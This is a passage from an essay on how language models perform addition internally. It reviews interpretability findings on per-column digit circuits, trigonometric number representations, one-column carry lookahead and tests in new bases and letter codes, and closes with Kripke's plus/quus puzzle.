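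None of these sums involved a carry, so each column was independent of the others. Baeumel and colleagues also copied the ones column of 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, into 347+231. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The neurons for the ones column therefore supply the 2 but not the carried 1. If the model works out the carry at all, it must do so elsewhere. *Close enough?* summarises an account by Wen and colleagues in which models hold the carry as a graded signal, and noise can push that signal across the boundary between two digits.

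These results support a rule for assembling an answer from its columns, but they don't show how the model gets 7+1=8 within a column. They are also evidence against a single table shared by all columns, like the one in the IBM 1620. In the Llama models and Olmo, the neurons for different columns are largely distinct, so 7+1 in the ones column and 7+1 in the hundreds column seem to be computed separately. A model like this would need to learn the same fact once for each of the three columns. Haiku may differ, since its "6 and 9" entry was also active for the leading digits of a cost in thousands.

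Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons of earlier studies are fragments of these circuits. They looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each column in each layer of Llama 3 8B. For example, a neuron for even results was in the ones circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The comparison was small and informal, but it shows that a neuron that looks like an isolated rule of thumb can have a regular place in a larger arrangement.

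### Damage and consistency

Feucht and colleagues silenced two neurons in Llama that respond to whether the numbers being added are odd or even. The first is active when an even number is added to an odd one, and the second when both are even. Silencing them made the answers to many sums less precise, whereas deleting one entry from a table of sums would affect only that sum.

The same test is harder to run on Haiku. The "6 and 9" feature is inactive for 36+58, so silencing it can't change the answer, whether the network stores its entries separately or produces them by a rule. A fair test would change the network's weights until it gets 6+9 wrong, then check whether the errors are limited to the 200 two-digit sums with those final digits.

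Another test is whether a model's answers obey the laws of arithmetic. Addition is commutative, so 36+59 and 59+36 must be equal. A model that adds angles will give the same answer in both orders as long as it treats both numbers alike, whereas a list could hold different values for 6+9 and 9+6. Only wrong answers can test this, because correct answers match under either method. GPT-J makes about 1,950 mistakes on the 10,000 sums, and if it adds angles, the same mistakes should tend to occur in both orders.

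A model that gets 36+59 wrong but 59+36 right could still be using a common rule, because it can process the two numbers differently before combining them. In Llama 3 8B, the second number reaches the final token at layer 15 and the first at layer 16. An error in transferring one of them could affect one sum but not the other, even if the step that combines them ignores their order.

Subtraction reverses addition, so a model that knows 36+59=95 should also know 95−59=36. On a dial, subtraction means turning backwards. The corresponding identity is

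$$\cos(\alpha-\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which uses the same products as addition, with one sign changed. A network that worked this way could use many of the same neurons for both operations.

The evidence is mixed on whether addition and subtraction share a mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their replacement test on problems of the form $a - 23$, and the helix scored 7.05 points, compared with 7.45 for the full activity. GPT-J therefore represents numbers in a similar way for both operations. But Baeumel and colleagues compared the hundred most important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B and found an overlap of only 19% in the ones column, 9% in the tens and 20% in the hundreds. Chance would produce less than 1%, but these overlaps are still well below what we would expect if one mechanism handled both operations. Llama could still have a rule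 for each operation, without a single structure that connects them.

### If a good list obeys every law

If a model gets every sum right, testing its answers for consistency can't show how it stores them. A complete and correct list of sums obeys every law of arithmetic, even if the model learned each sum separately.

A short formula shows that the entries come from a common rule only if it describes the network's mechanism. The usual argument from compression is that if a short formula describes what the network does, the entries are not independent, because anyone who knows the formula can work out the missing ones. But the correct addition table has a short description whatever mechanism produces it, so a short description of the answers doesn't show how the network produces them. The test is to replace part of the network with the formula and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

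A list for a dial with $n$ positions has $n^2$ entries, while the angle method needs $n$ positions and four products. For final digits, that is 100 entries against 10 positions, and for a dial with 100 positions, it is 10,000 against 100. The explanation can also take less work to check. To confirm a list, someone must test every pair, but a formula for a whole layer might let them put limits on its errors without running each case.

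*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* cites one attempt at such a formula, *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip et al., 2024). Yip and colleagues studied small networks that do modular addition, which is addition on a circle. They found that an MLP layer converts the cosine of half an angle into the cosine of the whole angle. The layer uses numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. One formula can then explain what many neurons do together, without describing how each neuron responds to every pair of numbers.

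*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies models trained on modular addition and subtraction in a synthetic multilingual task. For every pair of numbers, the researchers recorded the MLP's activity at the equals sign, then kept only its average and five repeating waves. The paper reports that this confirmed the waves' causal role in every language. A list of unrelated entries would probably not survive this reduction.

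In GPT-J, compression has so far worked only in part. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons that matter for addition and described each one with a combination of waves, which by their formula takes 27 fitted values instead of a grid of 10,000 activations. When they ran the model on these descriptions and replaced all other neurons with averages, it kept about 75% of the performance it had with the selected neurons' real activity. Each neuron's pattern is therefore simple, but the whole description still contains about 124,000 values and does not reduce the neurons as a group to the four products in the formula.

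The "Fourier fraction" from *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) could help show where Haiku's entries fall between a list and a formula. It is the share of a unit's variation that depends only on the sum of the two numbers. Over all hundred pairs of final digits, a perfect "ends in 5" feature would score 100%. A perfect "6 and 9" entry that responds to both orders would score about 18%, because it doesn't respond to 7+8 or the other pairs whose sums end in 5. A neuron that multiplied two cosines would score 50%, since half of its variation depends on the sum and half on the difference. Anthropic's researchers have run Haiku on all 10,000 two-digit sums, so they could calculate the fraction for its neurons as well as its features.

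Limited space is a strong reason to expect a model to break numbers into digits or remainders, but a weak reason to expect it to compute the final digit of a sum by a rule instead of storing the hundred possible entries. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has about 12,000 weights, so a table with one neuron per digit pair would occupy 1.2 million of the model's 8 billion weights. One neuron for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 would take 123 million, and a list of all sums of two six-digit numbers would not fit.

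## Does the machinery work on numbers and notations it has not met?

The usual way to check that someone can add, and hasn't just memorised some sums, is to give them a sum they have never seen. For a language model, a sum can be new in at least four ways, roughly in order of difficulty. Each makes a different demand on a model that has a digit-pair table:

| What is new | Example | What the model needs besides its entries |
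| --- | --- | --- |
| The pair of numbers | 347+219 | A way of combining entries across three columns |
| The length | 1,436+2,359 | A way of combining entries across any number of columns |
| The base | 25+16=42 in base 9 | New values for some entries and a new point at which to carry |
| The symbols | KR+PM, where each letter stands for a digit | A way of working out which digit each letter stands for |

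### New pairs of familiar digits

There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. A hundred well-chosen sums can show a model every pair of digits in every column, leaving no new digit pairs in the other 999,900. A system with a hundred correct table entries and a correct way of combining them, such as the IBM 1620, adds all million pairs correctly, wherever the entries came from. Success on new pairs rules out a memorised list of whole sums, but it can't show whether the model uses unified arithmetic or a shared heuristic.

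The test is harder when the numbers have no digits to reuse. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that do modular addition and treat each number as a single symbol, so a lookup table could not handle a pair left out of training by recombining entries it already had. According to the summary in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the network first memorised the sums it was trained on, then learned a general method, and finally removed the memorised part. So training can replace a lookup table with a general method, at least in a network that does nothing else. A language model that already had a correct entry for every digit pair would gain no accuracy from that change.

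*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) concludes that the models it tested rely heavily on closely related cases. Its tests leave a whole block of neighbouring pairs out of the training data, such as all sums of one number in the forties and another in the fifties. A model that relies on similar cases should then have a "hole", a patch of failures where the block was. After further training on base-9 addition, Llama-2-7B had such a hole. A Llama model trained further on ordinary addition did not, but its original training presumably included many ordinary sums.

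A model trained without a block of sums may still have the digit-pair entries it needs there, because many sums outside the block also add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The magnitude path is more vulnerable, since an entry for "something near 36 plus something near 60" covers only one patch of the grid and could lose all its examples. If the model adds as Haiku does, its answers inside the block should have the right last digit but the wrong size. Sorting the errors by whether the last digit or the size is wrong would show which path had failed to generalise.

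A model that has met a sum may not have met it with the numbers swapped. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 50,000 pairs of numbers of up to 20 digits, in both orders. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it got one order right and the other wrong for 13,324 pairs, or 27%. (The paper's abstract gives 20% as the maximum.) For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 15%. The researchers take these mismatches as direct evidence that the models have not grasped the rule.

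That seems too strong, because a model that makes many mistakes will have many mismatches. Llama 3.1 8B got only 43% of the sums right. If its success in one order were independent of its success in the other, it would get exactly one of the two right in $2 \times 0.43 \times 0.57$, or 49%, of pairs. The two orders agree more often than that. Some of that agreement must come from length, because very long sums tend to go wrong in either order. The count also depends on the criterion. With ten sampled answers per problem, 3,232 pairs met a threshold of five out of ten, but only 6 met a threshold of ten out of ten.

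Networks can learn to ignore the order of the numbers being added. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) reports training a model on a number system with seven elements. With 3,000 training examples, the model memorised all of them but did not reliably apply commutativity to new cases. It exceeded 99% accuracy on new cases when trained on 10,000 to 20,000 examples. An unfamiliar sign, ⊕, worked as well as the plus sign, so the model hadn't simply drawn on what it knew about ordinary sums.

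### Longer numbers

Haiku's rough estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, and 5 is about 2.5% of that. Two numbers below 1,000 add up to at most 1,998, and 5 is only 0.25% of that. For numbers with $n$ digits, the allowed error as a share of the largest sum is

$$\frac{5}{2(10^n - 1)} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-n},$$

so every extra digit requires an estimate ten times as precise.

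A table of rough sizes grows even faster. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five gives 441 pairs of rough sizes for numbers up to 99, but 40,401 for numbers up to 999. For six-digit numbers, there would be about 40 billion.

Suppose instead that the estimate stays accurate to 2.5%. For a sum near 1,600, it could be off by 40 in either direction, and about eight numbers in that range have the right last digit. Computing the last *two* digits exactly would settle which one is correct, because the candidates would then be 100 apart. But to get the last two digits of 436+359, the model has to carry from 6+9 into the tens column or store the answers for all 10,000 pairs of two-digit endings. The trick that lets Haiku add 36 and 59 without an explicit carry therefore doesn't extend to long numbers, which need some way of handling carries.

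A simpler approach is to make a small, separate estimate for each column, and *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models do roughly this. Longhand addition starts at the right, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must anticipate any carry. The paper proposes that models look only one column ahead. For 147+293, the tens digits 4 and 9 make 13, which is enough to determine that 1 must be added to the hundreds. For 147+255, the tens digits make 9, so the carry depends on the ones. A model that looks only at the tens has to guess, and a wrong guess gives 302 instead of 402.

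To test this, they wrote 100 three-digit sums of each of five kinds:

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the ones that stops at the tens | 236+125=361 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252+163=415 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Tens make 9, carry from the ones | 246+155=401 | 77% | 80% | 100% |
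| Tens make 9, no carry | 256+142=398 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time. Llama-3 writes three digits as a single token, so it can't produce the 4 in 402 without determining the other two digits. But Llama-3 needs two tokens for a six-digit answer, and there it had the same weakness. In 111,382+111,634=223,016, the carry starts in the tens column, passes through a pair of hundreds digits that add up to 9, and changes the last digit of the first token. Llama-3's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply for sums like this.

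The one-column rule is a good approximation, but the models do somewhat better than it predicts. Guessing should give 50% on the two hard kinds of problem, and Mistral and Gemma got between 71% and 86%. Always assuming a carry, or never assuming one, would have raised accuracy on one kind and lowered it on the other, so these models seem to have some information about the ones column. Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured, but they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. The most common total is 9, produced by 10 of the 100 pairs, so a rule that guesses when the total is 9 would be right about 95% of the time.

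*Modular Arithmetic* provides some evidence of the same limit inside a later model, Gemma 2 9B. When this model is about to write the hundreds digit, most of the neurons in its later layers distinguish the hundreds digits of the two numbers. A group of neurons that distinguishes the tens digits is active over only a few layers, and no group distinguishes the ones digits.

A small weakness in each column can add up to a large one in long sums. Suppose a model meets a column that makes 9 a tenth of the time and mishandles a fifth of those cases, roughly as Mistral and Gemma did. Each column that matters then has a 2% chance of causing an error, and a sum of two $n$-digit numbers has $n-1$ such columns, so accuracy should be about $0.98^{\,n-1}$. Yan and colleagues give figures by length for Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the models in the lookahead study:

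| Digits in each number | $0.98^{\,n-1}$ | Qwen2.5-7B, plain sums | Qwen2.5-7B, sums in a short text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92% | 91% | 98% |
| 10 | 83% | 79% | 87% |
| 15 | 75% | 71% | 80% |
| 20 | 68% | 58% | 68% |

The rough fit shows that one imperfect rule, repeated in every column, could produce this sort of decline, but it doesn't show that Qwen uses a one-column lookahead. Yan and colleagues instead explain accuracy at different lengths by a set of separate tricks, each for numbers of a particular length. Their main evidence is that many models get worse at four to six digits and then recover at eight to ten, which a single rule would not predict. Qwen's accuracy on plain sums hardly fits that pattern. It falls from 95% at four digits to 79% at nine, stays there until thirteen, and then falls again.

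Other evidence, including the apparent switches in Gemma-2-2b, points to methods that depend on length. In those experiments, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* gave the model two solved examples with the same numbers of digits before each problem, so the prompt already showed the format.

The lookahead is also less reliable when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and nine of the 37 possible column totals leave it ambiguous, compared with one of 19 for two numbers. Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on three-digit numbers fell from 99% with two numbers to about 60% with four. Accuracy for Mistral and Gemma fell from over 90% to about 40%. All three models have only 7 to 8 billion weights, and the study does not establish whether larger models use a longer lookahead.

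All of these failures can happen even when every table entry is correct. In the answer 302 for 147+255, the ones and tens digits are correct, and the error comes from choosing the hundreds digit too early. Carrying also seems to be present, since *Addition in Four Movements* reports that column sums and signs of a carry can be read from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, before the finished answer. On either view, the difficulty lies in how the model combines its facts, so a failure on long numbers is little evidence about whether "6 and 9 gives 5" and "6 and 8 gives 4" have a common source.

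### A new base

Changing the base tests that connection more directly, because it changes the addition facts. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches 9. Of the 81 pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less and keep their usual entries, while the other 36 need new ones. For example, 5+6 now ends in 2 instead of 1, so 25+16 is 42. Someone who gets the entries from a rule such as "count on, and drop any ten" only has to change "ten" to "nine". A model that stores the entries separately has to replace 36 of them or correct its answers afterwards, as Gemma did with off-by-one addition.

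Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. The model was the version of March 2023, so the results are now history. As a check that it had understood the base, they also asked it for the next number after a given one:

| Base | Not asked to work step by step | Asked to work step by step | Next number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
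| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but not add in it. Addition is repeated counting, so the model had what it needed to rebuild the addition table but did not use it. We would expect this failure if the shared lookup tables are a reused heuristic.

GPT-4 also did better in base 8 than in base 9, although base 8 is further from base 10. Switching to base 8 changes 28 of the 64 entries in the addition table, almost the same proportion as in base 9, so the two bases should have been about equally hard if GPT-4 had been adjusting one rule. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to exposure, since bases 8 and 16 are more common than 9 and 11. That suggests GPT-4 had learned something specific to base 8.

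But GPT-4 got 88.4% right in base 9 when it saw 16 worked examples and wrote out its own steps, so the limit was not fixed. This result is evidence about written working and doesn't show that the table behind GPT-4's immediate answers had changed.

Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse in an unfamiliar base if they had to answer quickly, but not if they had time to reason and revise. They concede that base 9 may be slightly harder in itself, because its sums tend to have more digits. They think one model can both reason and recite. GPT-4's results vary too much between bases to come from a single general method, and they are too good to come from a memorised decimal table alone.

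### New symbols for the digits

Replacing the digits with letters leaves addition exactly as it was. If K, R, P and M stand for 3, 6, 5 and 9, then KR+PM is still 36+59, with the same entries and the same carry. Yan and colleagues used ten such codes, one of which turns 7 into Y. Their problems ranged from two-digit sums to numbers of 20 digits:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters for digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
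| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 2.5% |

(The abstract gives 7.5% as the highest accuracy on these problems, but three of the models did better.) These figures, like GPT-4's results in base 9, come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

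Scoring only complete answers may exaggerate the drop. A model that chose each letter correctly 80% of the time would get a twelve-letter answer fully right only 7% of the time. Accuracy on the shortest sums, or the share of correct letters, would better show how much of the ability remains.

Training on one notation did not improve accuracy in the other. Qwen2.5-7B originally got 83% of sums right in digits and 0.6% in letters. After training on sums in digits, it got 97.2% right in digits and 0.0% in letters. After training on sums in letters, it got 30.7% right in letters and 0.0% in digits. If the model used the same machinery for both notations, training on one should have helped with the other. The 0.0% in digits is probably misleading, because a model that has learned to answer in letters could fail every problem in digits even if it could still do the arithmetic.

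For models trained to reason in writing before they answer, the paper reports how often a solution added the columns correctly. On problems in letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.1%, while a version trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, scored 19.8%, compared with 4.2% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Another language model marked the solutions, apparently not very reliably, since it credited Claude 3.5 Sonnet with correct column addition on only 82% of problems in digits. But the gap between 0.1% and 39.6% is probably too large to come from poor marking.

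### A missing rule or an unfamiliar code?

To add in a code where letters stand for digits, a model has to read the letters as digits, do the sum and turn the result back into letters. Yan and colleagues argue that a model that truly understands addition should do equally well in any notation. That standard doesn't separate the three steps, so a model that can add but misreads the letters or converts the result wrongly would appear unable to add.

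A simple control is to test the steps separately, asking the model in one prompt to translate KR and PM into digits and in another to add 36 and 59. If it can do both but can't add KR and PM directly, it is failing to chain the steps without writing anything down. Researchers could also check whether the "6 and 9" entry becomes active inside the model at the end of "KR+PM=". If it doesn't, the letters never reached the table. If it does and the answer is still wrong, the failure comes later. Many of the sums in words that de Varda and colleagues tested seem to have failed because the words never reached the table.

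The same issue arises for a model that adds by turning a dial. The dial has a position for 6 because training put one there, but it has none for R until the model works out what R means. So even a model with a perfect rule for combining angles would fail on a letter it could not place on the dial. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) regards this dependence as a sign that there is no rule. Its example is a network that has learned to place Paris, France and Europe at the right distances from one another. The network can identify Paris as being in Europe, but it can't identify Kyoto's continent if it has no position for Kyoto. On this view, the network has memorised a geometry and does not contain the general statement that a city in a country is also in that country's continent.

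That judgement seems too harsh for addition. GPT-J's arrangement of some numbers predicted where it placed others, and any method of adding must start from some representation of the numbers. A procedure that works for every number the system can represent still counts as a rule. The letter test also measures whether the system can connect a new symbol to an old representation, which is a useful but different ability.

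A symbol's old meaning can also interfere with how a model reads it in a new notation. When Yan and colleagues gave familiar digits one another's values, such as 0 for 1, performance collapsed. De Leeuw et al. (2025) study a similar problem in *Semantic Deception* by varying how much distracting meaning surrounds a simple symbolic addition.

Language models can sometimes use unfamiliar codes. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) gives evidence that models can solve analogies between strings of letters even when the alphabet is shuffled, replying to critics who had argued that they could do so only in the normal alphabet. The task involves no sums, so this evidence only makes it less likely that every failure with letters for digits reflects a general inability to use a new code.

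Yan and colleagues also found a sign of trouble with ordinary digits, without the code. When they added the rules of addition and some solved examples to the problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at carrying fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the examples. These figures rely on the same unreliable marking. If the model's immediate answers came from those rules, adding them to the prompt should not make it less accurate. However, longer prompts can reduce accuracy for many reasons.

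### Plus and quus

However many of these tests a model passes, it will have answered only finitely many sums, and more than one rule fits them. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and defined another operation, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57, \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

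Every sum this person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. For 36 and 59, plus gives 95 and quus gives 5. Kripke asked what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along. Testing the person on numbers up to 999 would not settle this, because someone could define another quus that departs from addition at 1,000.

Quus is artificial, but language models can follow rules that are close to addition without being addition. For example, a model might predict each carry from only the next column to the right, and assume no carry whenever that column's digits add up to 9. On three-digit sums below 1,000, it would get the hundreds digit wrong only when the tens digits add up to 9 and the ones carry, which happens about 4.5% of the time. Someone who tested it on twenty random sums would have roughly a 40% chance of seeing no mistake.

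Examining a system's mechanism can show where it will fail before anyone finds an example, which a list of correct answers cannot do. The IBM 1620's carrying procedure, for example, treats 57 and 1,000 the same way as other numbers. In Mistral and Gemma, simple classifiers could barely recover the ones digit of the answer while the models were writing the hundreds digit. That result suggested which sums to test.

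But knowing the mechanism doesn't completely answer Kripke's question. A mechanism is finite too, and any description of it goes beyond what we have observed. Ameisen and colleagues labelled Haiku's features using sums of numbers below 100. Calling one of them "the sum ends in 5", without adding "for numbers below 100", assumes that it responds the same way to larger numbers. A different circuit might also take over on longer numbers.

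It is also unclear what counts as a mistake in a language model's arithmetic. We could call the Pentium's wrong answers faulty division because Intel's engineers had intended the chip to divide. But nobody designed the circuit in Mistral that turns 147+255 into 302. We could describe it as adding with an error, or as perfectly following another rule that gives 302. The training text gives some reason to call it an error, since training rewards a model for matching what people write, and people mostly write 402. Yet that text contains only finitely many sums, so some version of quus fits all of them. Kripke raised the same difficulty about people, who have also done only finitely many sums, so it gives no special reason to deny that a language model adds.
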